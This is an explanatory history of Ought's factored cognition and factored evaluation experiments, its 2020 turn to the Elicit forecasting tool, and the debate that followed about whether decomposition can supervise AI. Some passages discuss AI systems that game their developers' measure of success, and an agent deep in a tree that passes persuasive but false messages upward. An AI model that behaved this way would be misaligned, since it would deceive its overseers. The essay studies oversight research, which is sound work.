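# Ought's 2020 turn from factored cognition experiments to forecasting tools

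## Ought's experiments with human participants, 2018 to 2019

Ought was a non-profit research lab in San Francisco that studied how to apply machine learning to questions that require thought and whose answers can't be quickly checked. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former researcher at Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab, founded it, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave it $525,000 in May 2018. Jungwon Byun joined as chief operating officer in June 2019. In 2018 and 2019, the lab's main work was a series of experiments in which people rather than AI systems tried to solve hard problems, or check solutions to them, in small pieces. Ought ended the experiments in late 2019 and then built Elicit, first a forecasting tool and later a tool for reading and reviewing research papers.

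The experiments addressed a problem with delegating questions to experts. In a June 2019 talk, Stuhlmüller gave the example of someone who wears glasses and wonders whether to have laser eye surgery. Many experts have relevant knowledge, but suppose they care only about the score the asker gives their answers (a fee for a human, a reward signal for a machine learning system). One expert answers that the risks outweigh the benefits, and another that the surgery pays for itself within ten years. The asker can't tell which answer is better. Waiting to see the outcome takes too long, and following the experts' full reasoning would require learning everything they know, which the asker hoped to avoid by consulting them.

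Ought's candidate solution was factored cognition, which meant splitting a hard thinking task into small steps and giving each step to someone who does not see the whole. That person may not even know the overall question, whereas engineers who divide up the work at a car company know they are building a car. "Decomposition" refers both to breaking a question into subquestions and to the resulting set of subquestions. *Factored Cognition*, Ought's introduction to the project, includes a thought experiment in which a person has fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question. The person also has 100 assistants, copies of themselves who each get fifteen minutes but work so fast that their answers come back at once. With this help, the person can do much more than they could alone. The thought experiment then gives every assistant 100 assistants, and so on down, and asks which tasks, if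 any, would stay out of reach.

### Why people stood in for machines

Whether thinking can be divided into parts like this mattered for two proposals about training AI systems. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described iterated amplification, a method for tasks too hard for a person to demonstrate or grade. A person breaks a question into subquestions, gives these to several copies of the current model, and combines their answers into one. The model then trains on these combined answers until it can give similar ones alone. Copies of the improved model then help the person produce somewhat better answers, and the cycle repeats.

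All of this assumes that a person can coordinate several copies to do better than one copy would. Christiano and colleagues found that the method worked on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, but they used a hand-coded algorithm in place of the person. They added that the tests did not show whether humans can decompose interesting real tasks, which Ought set out to investigate.

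The other proposal was debate, described in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a less informed human judge picks the winner. The paper's central claim, which it treated as something to test, was that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. (Researchers are still working on the scheme, as in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026).) In 2018, AI systems were mostly weaker than the people who would judge them, so Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters more knowledge than the judge, in place of better reasoning, by letting them see something the judge couldn't.

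Ought used people for every role in its experiments because its staff thought the machine learning of the day could not yet do open-ended reasoning. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) made the general case for experiments of this kind. Failures in such experiments are hard to interpret, however, because the method might have worked with more skilled or patient participants.

### Relays and reading tests

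By July 2018, Ought had run only informal tests with one user at a time. It ran its first two larger experiments that autumn. Ben Goldhaber, a contractor, led the more unusual one, in which players programmed in relay. They worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both mathematical insight and working code. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then left for good, and a new player continued from the existing notes and code.

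Ought (2018) counted 98 sign-ups and 281 attempts on 40 problems, totaling about 47 hours of work. Players solved four problems, but each problem received only about 70 minutes of work on average, and one of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a typical problem. Only 25 of the problems received at least five attempts.

Some players spent their whole ten minutes reading a long document of earlier attempts. The longest chain ran to 41 players and still failed, probably because of a one-line bug that nobody found in the time they had. Players did best when the person before them had left a small, clear next task or had written tests that showed whether a piece of code was right. Goldhaber and Owain Evans, who advised on the project, later concluded that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient at such problems than one person working alone. They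 were uncertain because they had run no controlled comparison, and skill varied so much that some players could not have solved the puzzles under any arrangement.

The other experiments of that autumn used Mosaic, a web app that arranges work as a tree. A participant sees one question and either answers it or asks subquestions, which go to other participants. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations worked mainly on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test. They usually had 90 seconds per turn. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so most trees were unfinished when the session ended.

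In response, Ought came to prefer character limits to time limits, because time limits made participants frantic. It also introduced "oracles", participants with full information and no time limit. They answered the subquestions that everyone expected to be decomposable, and left the doubtful ones to the other participants. At the end of 2018, Ought concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and that these tests had probably not reached the hard part.

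### From producing answers to checking them

Until March 2019, Ought's experiments all used factored generation, in which participants use decomposition to produce an answer. Ought then switched to factored evaluation, in which participants use decomposition to check or compare answers that others have produced. In Ought's example, the generation task is to list all the nouns in a sentence, and the evaluation task is to decide whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer.

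Ought gave four reasons for the switch in an October 2019 progress update. One reason was that if experts can already produce good answers, there is no point in rebuilding their ability out of tiny steps, and it makes more sense to find a way to judge their answers. The experts Ought most wanted to use in this way were future machine learning systems. Another was that checking an answer is often easier than producing it, as with a Sudoku.

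Another reason to move to factored evaluation came from the experiments. Any task of interest needed an enormous tree of subtasks. Oracles could shrink the tree by answering whole branches, and an adversary could then choose which branches to expand, winning if it found one where decomposition failed. But a game with an adversary is already close to factored evaluation.

The remaining reason was that factored evaluation ranks attempts, so it can supply the reward for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outcomes that score well. Imitation learning instead trains a model to reproduce examples of human behaviour, such as worked decompositions. A model that can't copy an example exactly will produce imperfect attempts, and the example alone isn't enough to determine which is least bad.

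Only one of the four points, the one about tree size, was based on what participants had done. The Sudoku comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a Sudoku solution can be checked quickly and with certainty, while the answers to Ought's questions could not.

The new experiments were structured as a game. One participant, the judge, had to answer a question, such as what the author of a music review on the site Pitchfork thought of the album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, and so never saw the full review. Two other participants, the experts, had the full text and each proposed an answer. One expert was honest, while the other was malicious and tried to get the judge to choose a plausible but wrong answer. Both could quote from the review, but neither could fake a quotation or its position in the text. The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing an answer.

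Each of those questions started a new game. The honest and malicious experts both answered it, and a different judge, who saw only that small question, had to choose between their answers. That judge could also ask questions before choosing. The process stopped when a judge could choose without asking any.

In his talk, Stuhlmüller gave an example from a version that used Wikipedia articles. The question is whether Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan for an aircraft carrier of ice and wood pulp, could have worked. The two possible answers are that the approach was fundamentally flawed and that it could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. A judge who has never heard of the project can't choose, and asks for the best argument for the first answer. The reply cites the television programme *MythBusters*, whose presenters built a boat from the material. Assessing the strength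 of that argument leads, a few levels down the tree of questions, to whether the presenters doubted that the method would work at full scale. One expert offers a quotation about the material being bulletproof, and the other offers one in which the presenters built a small boat but doubted the rest. Anyone can choose between these, and the result passes back up the tree. The malicious expert got a reward for fooling the judge, but the honest expert was not paid for winning; Ought relied on people doing the right thing. Stuhlmüller hoped that within about a year the experiments would give "relatively conclusive evidence" on whether the scheme can work, at least for limited sets of questions.

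### Christiano's case for the experiments

Paul Christiano, who had devised iterated amplification, published the fullest argument for this work in July 2019, disclosing that he sat on Ought's board and had donated to it. He argued that training pushes a machine learning system toward whatever objective its developers can measure, so even when nothing goes wrong, the system resembles an expert who works only for a high score. Someone therefore has to design a score that rewards experts for revealing what they know. Factored evaluation was a major part of Christiano's best guess at how to do that, and a later version could replace the human participants with AI systems. He wanted the human version to work well at scale before AI systems capable of taking part existed. He expected to learn enough in the process to revise the scheme heavily or reject it.

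One reader objected that practically every institution has this problem, and that economists must have a large literature on it. Christiano agreed that there is a literature on contracts and incentives, but replied that it mostly assumes somebody can eventually observe the outcome, as a firm sees its profits. He did not know of institutions that do well when there is no trusted expert, no trusted person who can follow an expert's explanation, and no way to see what eventually works.

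### What the games taught

By October 2019, more than 60 participants were working a combined total of over 150 hours a week. Ought reported that it had not yet shown that factored evaluation worked reliably, even on reading comprehension.

Good strategies had not emerged through play. Ought had expected that rules, feedback and a desire to win would lead people to discover what to ask and when. Participants did invent tactics, but these tended to fit the quirks of the game and of Pitchfork reviews, and Ought wanted methods that would work for other questions too. It concluded that a few people with some background in probability and logic should work on strategies full time. One of the more promising ideas was to have each expert set out a complete argument in a standard form at the start, and then to check the arguments.

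Mistakes were a second difficulty. Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question, and a single error could let the malicious expert win. If a task has ten steps that must all be right, and each is right 95% of the time independently of the others, the whole task is right only about 60% of the time. Ought responded by giving the same step to several people and having them vote.

The trees were again too large, a problem that had helped drive Ought away from factored generation. In an extreme case, 22 participants worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions, and the root question still had no answer after more than two months. Ought then tried a variant in which the two experts agree on one path to explore and concede the rest. This variant is close to debate as Irving and colleagues had designed it, where the two sides follow a single line of argument.

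Alongside the games, William Saunders led a side project to test whether a language model could decompose problems. The team used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to build a system for Complex Web Questions, a dataset with questions such as which of the schools Ernest Rutherford attended was founded most recently. The system split each question into subquestions, submitted them to Google and combined the results. It answered about 30% of the questions correctly. On a second task, estimating quantities such as the number of cells in a frog, its steps matched human steps 15% of the time. Ought called this weak initial evidence that training language models to decompose problems might be promising.

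### The film-review experiment

In January 2020 Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by Saunders and five colleagues. The paper reported the programme's most carefully measured result. The experiment was much more modest than the games. Experts wrote out each argument in advance, and judges checked it one step at a time, with no live questioning.

An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it, for instance that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. The expert then built a claim tree, with the main claim at the top, subclaims supporting it, and quotations from the review as evidence for each subclaim. A different expert added rebuttals, which also had to be quotations. Each claim had three versions. A judge saw only the claim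 at depth 0, the claim with quotations at depth 1, and the full tree, including subclaims, at depth 2.

Each judge saw a single step, whereas a judge in debate normally reads the whole exchange. Judges estimated the probability of a subclaim given the quotations shown, or of the main claim assuming all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged every step. Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones, using 2,722 judgments. More than half of those judgments, 1,552, were of the 207 steps in the depth-2 trees.

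Two settings determine how probabilities are turned into a verdict. The first is a percentile, which reduces the judgments on a step to one number. For example, the 25th percentile of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% is 17.5%. The second is a threshold that this number must reach for the step to pass. The whole claim counts as true only if every step passes.

Judges who saw only the bare claim did no better than chance. Their median credence was 50% for true and false claims alike, which confirms that they could not simply guess the answers. The best depth-2 result came from the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%. At those settings 10 true claims passed (true positives) and 14 failed (false negatives), while 1 false claim passed (a false positive) and 24 failed (true negatives). From these counts:

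- Precision, the share of passed claims that were in fact true, is 10 / (10 + 1) = 0.91.
- Recall, the share of true claims that passed, is 10 / (10 + 14) = 0.42.
- Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, is (10 + 24) / 49 = 0.69.

Someone who called every claim false would have been right on 25 of the 49 claims, an accuracy of 0.51. Ought cared most about precision, since accepting a false claim is the error that a dishonest expert wants. But the 1st percentile is close to the lowest judgment, so at these settings a single judgment below 23%, on any step, was usually enough to reject a claim. The method accepted few false claims because it accepted few claims at all, only 11 of the 49.

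Other settings did worse, as a comparison of the best depth-2 result with three further settings shows.

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Across the last three rows, accuracy falls from 0.67 to 0.55, not far above what always answering "false" would score. Ought called the method brittle and attributed this to disagreement among the judges, whose probabilities for the same step varied widely. The judges also tended to believe claims, with average credences mostly above 50% even for false ones.

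Ought manually reviewed the wrong verdicts at the middle setting (25th percentile, 50% threshold). In eight of the nine cases where a false claim passed, judges had failed to notice that part of the claim had no support. Rebuttals had to be quotations, which made it hard to point out missing evidence. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotations mentioned "rich kids" and "brats". Remarks scattered through the review make it clear that the reviewer meant immature adults, but no short quotation shows this. Ought expressed the pattern as P(S | q) > 0.6 and P(S | q, t) < 0.1, where S is a claim, q is a quotation and t is the full text. This means the claim is likely given the quotation alone but very unlikely given the full text.

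Twelve true claims failed at the same setting. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed substantially to eight of these failures. In six, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect, such as when a reviewer conveys approval over a whole paragraph without stating it in any one sentence. Larger trees might help with such evidence, as Ought expected, but nobody had tried them.

Ought acknowledged several limits. It had chosen the percentiles and thresholds after seeing the data, so the 0.69 score comes from settings picked because they scored well. Its own employees, who knew the purpose of the experiment, wrote the claims and the trees, under instructions to choose claims that suited depth-2 trees. The judges' instructions changed slightly during the experiment. The most serious limit concerned the promise of factored cognition, that more steps let people with little context handle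 harder material. Depth 2 had not yet shown a clear gain over depth 1, even though some depth-2 judges could read more text.

Ought hoped to run further trials with trees of depth 5 and with claims about whole collections of books, fixing the settings in advance. It did not run them because it had already ended the experiments and was turning to forecasting.

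## What the October 2020 post argued

Ought's turn to forecasting became public gradually over 2020. In February, Ought announced $3.8 million in new donations, including about $2.6 million from Open Philanthropy, $900,000 from Christiano and $150,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It wrote that it was working "in small-scale settings, mostly with human experts", and did not mention that the experiments had ended. Ought wanted machines to help with questions such as whether to buy a house or which products a company should build next. According to Ought, people answer these by thinking about their values, gathering and weighing evidence, and comparing plans. It mentioned forecasting only as something people sometimes do when comparing plans.

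By late July, Ought had a working version of Elicit and was trying it on other people's questions. In *Delegate a forecast*, a post on the EA Forum (the effective altruism movement's discussion site), staff members Amanda Ngo and Eli Lifland offered to spend up to an hour forecasting any question with a continuous answer, such as a date or an amount. They wanted to learn whether people would delegate predictions, and what is lost when a question someone cares about is turned into a probability distribution. They said the work extended Ought's earlier research on delegating reasoning because it involved breaking a forecaster's thinking into smaller steps.

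One person asked when OpenAI's API, the service developers use to access its language models, would reach $100 million in total revenue, if it ever did. Ought's forecaster split this into whether OpenAI would charge for the service (94%), when it would start charging, whether revenue would ever reach $100 million (90%) and how long that would take. The median answer was 17 April 2022. Although this was decomposition, one person did every step and saw the whole question throughout.

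The post that introduced Elicit ends with the question of when a daughter's passport will arrive, as an example of what should one day be as easy to answer as next week's weather. A parent asked this question, and the forecast, based on official figures for the passport backlog, had a median of 3 October. The passport came on 7 August, though one miss is little evidence of a forecaster's skill.

That post, *Automating reasoning about the future at Ought*, lists no individual author. Byun announced it on 9 November 2020 on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, a discussion site for rationality and AI. The October date comes from the post's web address, but a later link to the same post has 9 November in the address, so October may be a mistake.

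### Which forecasts Ought wanted to serve

Judgmental forecasting relies mainly on human judgement because the data for a statistical model are missing. It is typically used to forecast rare events, such as the arrival of a new technology, and the behaviour of people who are themselves reasoning, such as a company's competitors. Ought placed three examples on a spectrum from quantitative to qualitative.

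Google was at the quantitative end, with algorithms that predict advertising revenue in 30-second increments. Ought did not plan to help with that. A draft report on when transformative AI might arrive, by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, relied more on judgement. Cotra had gathered data on hardware prices, spending on computation and algorithmic progress, and had modelled how each would develop. But Cotra needed judgement to break the question into how much computation such an AI system would need and how much would be available. The experts Cotra consulted also estimated quantities from experience instead of building their own models. Ought expected Elicit to be useful for parts of projects like this.

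The most qualitative example was Alex Beal's breakdown of whether the US Supreme Court would overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that established a constitutional right to abortion, if President Trump nominated a new justice. Beal combined probabilities in the usual way, but based them on beliefs about Trump and the court rather than on a dataset. Ought wanted Elicit to be the most useful tool for this kind of reasoning. It admitted that separating qualitative from data-based reasoning was a simplification, since most forecasters mix the two.

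Cotra and Beal had both broken down their questions for their own purposes, whereas in the earlier experiments Ought had to recruit people and assign them questions to decompose. A tool that forecasters wanted to use anyway might collect decompositions as a by-product, and Ought's product plan depended on this possibility.

### The argument for automating judgement

Ought began by claiming that forecasts underlie almost all decisions. A company deciding whether to spend $10 million on advertising this month is asking two conditional questions: how much revenue it will make if it buys the ads, and how much if it doesn't. It can then decide whether the difference is worth the cost.

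The example is simple because everyone at the company presumably agrees that more revenue is better. Someone choosing between a job they believe in and one that would teach them more also needs forecasts, but has to decide what matters to them as well. Ought had put values first on its list in February. The October argument is more convincing if it claims only that most decisions involve forecasts, not that they consist entirely of them.

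Statistical models can't supply all of these forecasts, as the pandemic had made obvious. Ought quoted a finance chief at the software company Autodesk who said current conditions had made every earlier model useless. In El Paso, Texas, human judgement had helped officials predict peaks in infections more accurately than purely quantitative models did. But only some organisations can afford trained forecasters, and nobody hires one to find out whether a small project will launch on time. Ought concluded that good forecasts could become common only if machines did most of the forecasting work.

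Ought then argued that nobody yet had a convincing way to train machines for this. Developers usually trained language models by imitation learning, as with GPT-3, which learned from huge collections of human text. Ought thought this approach "probably won't scale to significantly surpass human abilities". Reinforcement learning can surpass them, as it did with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. But ​while a game of Go soon produces a result to learn from, a forecast about 2040 can't be scored until 2040, which is far too slow for training.

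Ought concluded that making machines outdo people would probably require pairing one of these two methods with something else. It suggested factored cognition, factored evaluation or debate, and called all of them "yet unproven". This connected forecasting to the lab's original purpose. Forecasting would be useful in itself and also serve as "a proving ground for aligned delegation of thinking more generally", where aligned delegation means that the machine thinks as its user would with more knowledge, wisdom and time.

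The argument depends on two guesses about machine learning, and Ought hedged both. Even if both were right, they would show only that existing training methods lacked something, not that decomposition could supply it. To judge that, a reader would want to know how well decomposition had worked so far.

### What Ought left out

The post's only words on that subject are "yet unproven". It does not mention that Ought had spent two years on experiments with human participants. Ought's announcement on the EA Forum, posted in almost the same words on LessWrong, adds only that Ought had built Elicit since "wrapping up factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019". Neither text gives any results, explains why the experiments ended, or discusses whether forecasting would avoid the disagreement among judges that had been a problem in the film-review experiment.

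Ought openly summarized the film-review paper, including the finding that the method was brittle, two entries below the announcement on its list of updates. But readers had to connect the paper's results to the announcement themselves.

Ought did not say that it had given up on factored cognition. It called judgmental forecasting "a focus area" on its *Updates* page. An undated research page from Ought lists forecasting alongside a description of factored cognition.

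In a talk to students, Ngo (2020) came closer to giving a reason for the new approach. Ngo said that machine learning is less useful when a question is vague, training data are scarce, or good answers are hard to tell from bad ones. Ought responded by breaking reasoning into components that it could automate and evaluate separately. Ngo described this as more incremental, with Ought building a system that already helped people reason and adding better machine learning as it became available. This explains why a lab might want a product, but not how the experiments contributed to that decision.

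When asked about the limits of forecasting, Ngo said it works best over short periods with quick feedback, and that there was little research on how well people forecast the distant future. Ought hoped to break distant questions into parts that people could judge better. So in Ngo's account, too, the long-term forecasts Ought cared about most would depend on decomposition working.

### Elicit as a forecasting tool

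In 2020 users did most of the thinking in Elicit, and the software turned their beliefs into a probability distribution. A user could enter probabilities for ranges of outcomes, which Ought called bins, or enter percentiles, and could attach notes to either. Elicit then fitted a curve to the entries as closely as possible and showed other beliefs that they implied. It also saved each version of a forecast, so users could later work out whether they had missed a consideration or given one too much weight. Users could also get alerts when prediction markets moved.

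In an invented example, a manager thinks a project has a 20% chance of finishing before 1 February, a 60% chance of finishing before 1 March, and a 10% chance of finishing after 1 May. The first two numbers imply a 40% chance of finishing in February (60 − 20). The chance of finishing in March or April must be 30% (100 − 60 − 10). If the February probability is spread evenly over the month, the median finishing date is around 21 February.

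After seeing these numbers, the manager might decide that 30% is too low for March and April, because the last two projects both slipped into spring. If the manager raises it to 45% and changes nothing else, the probabilities add up to 115%. Unlike a spreadsheet, which would leave the manager to fix this, Elicit accepted inconsistent entries and found a curve that came close to them. The manager could look at the curve, adjust the numbers and look again.

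Ngo demonstrated the same back-and-forth with the example of a student who wonders how many of ten favourite companies would offer them a job after a master's degree. Past graduates had received between one and three offers on average, so the student starts there. The student then shifts some probability towards the low end because the economy is weak, and some towards three or four because they could switch to a more employable degree. Elicit reports a median of 1.8, which seems low to the student, so they adjust the entries until it reaches 2. A friend who expects between two and six offers makes a separate forecast, and Elicit shows where the two disagree most and suggests a bet.

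None of this was very sophisticated, and some users wanted more. Elicit could only give the median of a revenue forecast, but a business owner in the July trial asked for the expected value, since much of a new venture's worth can lie in a small chance of huge success.

### The planned handover

Ought planned for machines to take over the thinking gradually. Elicit would learn by imitating the reasoning steps that users entered, and users would correct its suggestions. It would start with modest suggestions, such as a similar question on another forecasting site or a warning that two beliefs conflict. Later it would suggest factors that the user hadn't considered, and eventually it would propose whole decompositions, with the user mainly checking its work.

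For the manager, this might begin with a language model prompting them to specify whether "finish" means the first release or the final sign-off. The model could look up how late comparable projects had run, and turn a remark like "most likely by the end of February" into a curve for the manager to accept or reject. It might then flag that the date depends on a supplier. In the last stage, it would estimate the remaining coding, the testing and the legal approval separately, then combine the estimates into a forecast. Even if the manager couldn't judge the final curve, they might know that legal approval never takes less than three weeks.

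That last step applies factored evaluation in a product. But unlike a judge in Ought's experiments, the manager can see the entire forecast and faces no malicious expert. Ordinary use of Elicit would therefore be a much easier test of the method than the experiments had been.

The plan also relied heavily on imitating users, although Ought had just argued that imitation probably wouldn't take machines far beyond human ability. User feedback doesn't remove the problem, because users can only correct mistakes they notice. If Elicit were to reason better than its users, much would depend on users checking its work in parts. A list of factors can also look fine while leaving out the one that matters, and this is as easy to miss as the missing support in the film-review experiment.

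Ought soon began the automation. In December 2020, Byun posted *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant*, inviting LessWrong readers to try features built on GPT-3, including one that split a vague query into subquestions or factors.

### The objection over LessWrong

Whether Elicit could learn to reason from its users depended on what they entered into it. In November 2020, Ought and LessWrong launched a feature that let writers embed yes-or-no questions in posts and comments. Ought's *Embedded Interactive Predictions on LessWrong* explained that a writer created a question in Elicit and pasted its link into the text, and readers clicked on a bar to give a probability. Ought hoped the feature would make forecasting more common and help it learn how people think about the future, so that it could automate more of the process.

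Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, read the announcement from Ought and then its post on forecasting, and couldn't see how one served the other. Elicit was supposed to learn from the reasoning behind predictions, which Demski understood as something like a map of an argument with probabilities attached. LessWrong would supply only the probabilities. If a hundred readers each click on 70%, Elicit has a hundred numbers and no idea why anyone chose them. (Users who linked their LessWrong and Elicit accounts could add notes to their predictions, but only in Elicit.)

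Byun, posting as jungofthewon, replied that Ought wanted to support all kinds of forecasts and collect many predictions that others could reuse for new questions. Ought might also learn how to make predicting easier. If authors used the feature to break up arguments or make vague concepts measurable, Ought could start linking predictions to the text around them. A model might then use a paragraph to predict which forecast should come next. But Byun wrote that the feature was mostly "a quick experiment that both teams were pretty excited about".

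Demski found most of this reasonable but thought the part about learning from surrounding text was more speculative. He suggested embedding several linked questions, so that readers could give separate probabilities for an argument's premises, its conclusion and the connection between them. Byun agreed that Ought was interested in this kind of thing. Linked questions would have met the objection, because the answers would show where readers thought an argument failed. The feature Ought had launched collected single numbers, so Demski's point still applied to it. In December 2021 a LessWrong user who reviewed it favorably found that Elicit's page for yes-or-no questions was down.

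## Whether the experiments justified the change of course

The film-review scores of January 2020 were the last results Ought published from its experiments with people. Evans (2020) shared them on LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. About three years later Wei Dai, a long-time contributor to discussions of AI alignment, left a comment calling the results inconclusive and noting that the further experiments had never appeared. He asked what had happened and what it implied for alignment schemes based on factored cognition. As of September 2025, his was the only comment on the post.

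Dai had the facts right. Ought lists no later report on experiments with human participants. On this reading, 49 small claim trees had settled very little, and Ought changed course without having answered its main question.

Part of the answer Dai wanted already existed in Ought's *AMA* ("ask me anything"), held on the EA Forum in August 2022. Stuhlmüller explained there why the lab had come to prefer research tied to a product. During the experiments, he wrote, choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. The candidates included reasoning about essays, SAT questions, film reviews and forecasts. When an experiment failed, the team couldn't tell whether factored cognition was at fault or whether a simpler task would have given it a fairer test. The findings seemed "brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task".

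That is a good reason to stop running experiments of that kind. But it doesn't show whether decomposition works, and it isn't a reason to prefer forecasting, which Stuhlmüller included among the tasks that had been hard to choose between.

### Wentworth's case against splitting problems

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought the answer had been obvious before the results came in. In an August 2022 essay, which he introduced as one of a series of "uncharitable rants", he criticized all proposals that split a problem among workers who each see little of it. These included the tree of assistants who have their own assistants, which he called "The Infinite Bureaucracy". He wrote the essay to convey his intuitions and warned that his considered views were usually kinder.

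Wentworth's main evidence came from ordinary working life. He argued that most bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, but bureaucracies still work badly because it is hard to coordinate people and to divide work cleanly between them. One of his examples was a business owner who needs a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the contract is for, and the lawyer knows the law. Wentworth expected an owner who was also a legal expert to end up with a much better contract than the two of them would together. People have had a financial incentive to solve this problem for centuries.

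A commenter who had worked on engineering teams said that ten people can design a better device than one person can, but they have to keep explaining things to each other until their understanding of the project overlaps heavily. For example, the best fix for a problem with a laser may be a different algorithm, and someone who knows only about the laser won't think of it. The commenter expected the project to collapse if the ten were replaced by a hundred people who each had a tenth of the time.

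Another commenter objected that nearly all companies that sell for more than $100 million have over 100 employees, so dividing up work must be effective. Wentworth replied that a hundred people also have a hundred times as many hours as one person. For factored cognition, the question is whether a group can get as much done when nobody in it does a large share of the thinking. He also wrote that the approach would be useful for aligning AI only if the large majority of real cognitive problems were divisible, so an endless supply of counterexamples would be enough to rule it out. That standard makes sense for a general method of supervising AI systems, but a method for checking medical trials could be valuable without meeting it.

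Wentworth's experimental evidence came from Ought's relay experiment. A participant had told him that the shared document was mostly useless and that players kept repeating each other's work. Eventually someone, supposedly the same person most times, would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle alone. This account only partly matches the official write-up, though Wentworth thought it basically did. Goldhaber and Evans also doubted that relays were efficient, but less firmly, and some handovers had gone well. The relay was also an odd test of decomposition, since nobody divided the puzzle beforehand.

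### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, was more hopeful about factored cognition than Wentworth, but he too had expected the relay to go badly. Before anyone had played, he wrote on Facebook that ten-minute turns seemed nearly hopeless for one Project Euler puzzle. He predicted a more than fiftyfold slowdown, which would mean over 250 hours of work, or 1,500 players with ten minutes each. For an easier puzzle, he thought the fifth player might just ignore the first four and work out the answer, which is close to what Wentworth's informant described.

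This affects how much anyone can learn from the relay. If an optimist and a sceptic both think an experiment has a 90% chance of failing, its failure gives neither a reason to move towards the other's view. Wentworth and Shah disagreed about factored cognition for other reasons.

Shah also recalled, though he warned that his memory was shaky, that Ought had focused on the hardest cases to find the idea's weak points. In a separate discussion, a commenter wrote that Ought tended to try things that would support a safety case if they worked, rather than things that would rule out factored cognition if they failed. Ought's own reports fit these accounts only loosely. At the end of 2018 it believed it had probably not reached the hard part, and for the film reviews it picked claims that suited small trees.

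Most of the exchange was about how far AI systems resemble office staff. Shah first argued that staff in a typical bureaucracy don't share its goals, whereas copies of one AI system could. Wentworth asked why this would be true of systems trained to imitate people. He also thought good intentions wouldn't be enough. Someone far down the tree might ignore their question and send up a message saying that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is compelling, the people above will pass it on. An enormous tree would produce many such messages, and the one that reached the top would get there because it was persuasive, whether or not it was true.

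Shah replied that he was imagining a system that just tries to do the task and has no other human wants. He admitted that getting such a system was probably "the hard part". Dai, who was himself sceptical of the infinite tree, asked why shared goals and unlimited free labour wouldn't fix the problems of human organisations. He pointed out that most inefficiency in economists' models comes from people having different interests. Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who broadly wanted the same thing, and they had plenty of coordination problems.

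Shah's point about preparation was stronger. An organisation has to teach its way of working to every new member, while a developer who reuses one model for every role has to establish the protocol only once, and so can develop a much more elaborate one with the same budget. Shah suspected that the relay players would have done significantly better if they had agreed on a protocol in advance.

Wentworth accepted this but wrote that if so much depended on protocols, testing them on people should be a high priority. He credited Ought with doing roughly that. Ought had come to a similar view by October 2019, but the experiments ended within months. Ought therefore never measured the performance of trained participants using a carefully designed protocol, which would have been the most informative result for Wentworth and Shah.

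Shah's remaining argument was that a very large tree of agents would have strategies available that no human organisation has. If each agent can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate a tree of 2^100 agents, or about 10^30. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that one could defend any idea by saying that everything might change at an enormous scale. Shah agreed that size is a reason for optimism only if each larger group does at least slightly better than the smaller one before it. He was fairly confident about the first step because he thought small teams beat individuals. The film-review experiment had tested such a step, from depth 1 to depth 2, and had shown no clear gain.

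Ought's founders stayed out of most of this. Stuhlmüller complained that the essay's format, a deliberately one-sided rant, leaves others to correct its mistakes. Byun called the essay an interesting perspective and said the team might go back and comment on it.

### Ought's return to decomposition

In a 2024 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, the founders described the turn as much less of a break. Stuhlmüller said that their approach was in many ways still the same, and that Ought could have run the same experiments on models instead of people if the models had existed in 2017. Byun added a motive that had little to do with the experiments' results. Researchers publish their work and then depend on someone else to use it, and Byun and Stuhlmüller, both "product people at heart", wanted a more direct effect. Byun dated the decision to build a product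 to the start of 2021, which leaves out the 2020 forecasting tool.

Ought's work once it had usable models is one test of the claim of continuity. It certainly went back to decomposition. In April 2022, Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* made the case for process supervision, which means checking or training the steps by which a system reaches an answer, rather than training the whole system on its final results. Ought wanted people to be able to trust AI systems the way astronomers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope, which they expected to work before they had seen it do so because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them. Ought also expected process supervision to help with long-range forecasts and to give systems fewer chances to game their developers' measure of success.

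Ought wrote that "the fundamental problem" was to reduce long tasks to short ones that make sense on their own, and it equated this with factored cognition. Its participants had struggled to do this in 2019, but the argument still depended on it being possible.

Ought acknowledged that researchers in computer vision and language processing had replaced structured systems with ones trained end to end, meaning that all the parts are adjusted together to improve the final result. The structured systems now performed much worse. Developers also face a constant temptation to train a well-organised system end to end to gain some performance, after which its parts no longer do what their labels suggest. Ought hoped that a system made of checked parts might reject such changes to itself, but conceded that this would work only in a narrow range of cases.

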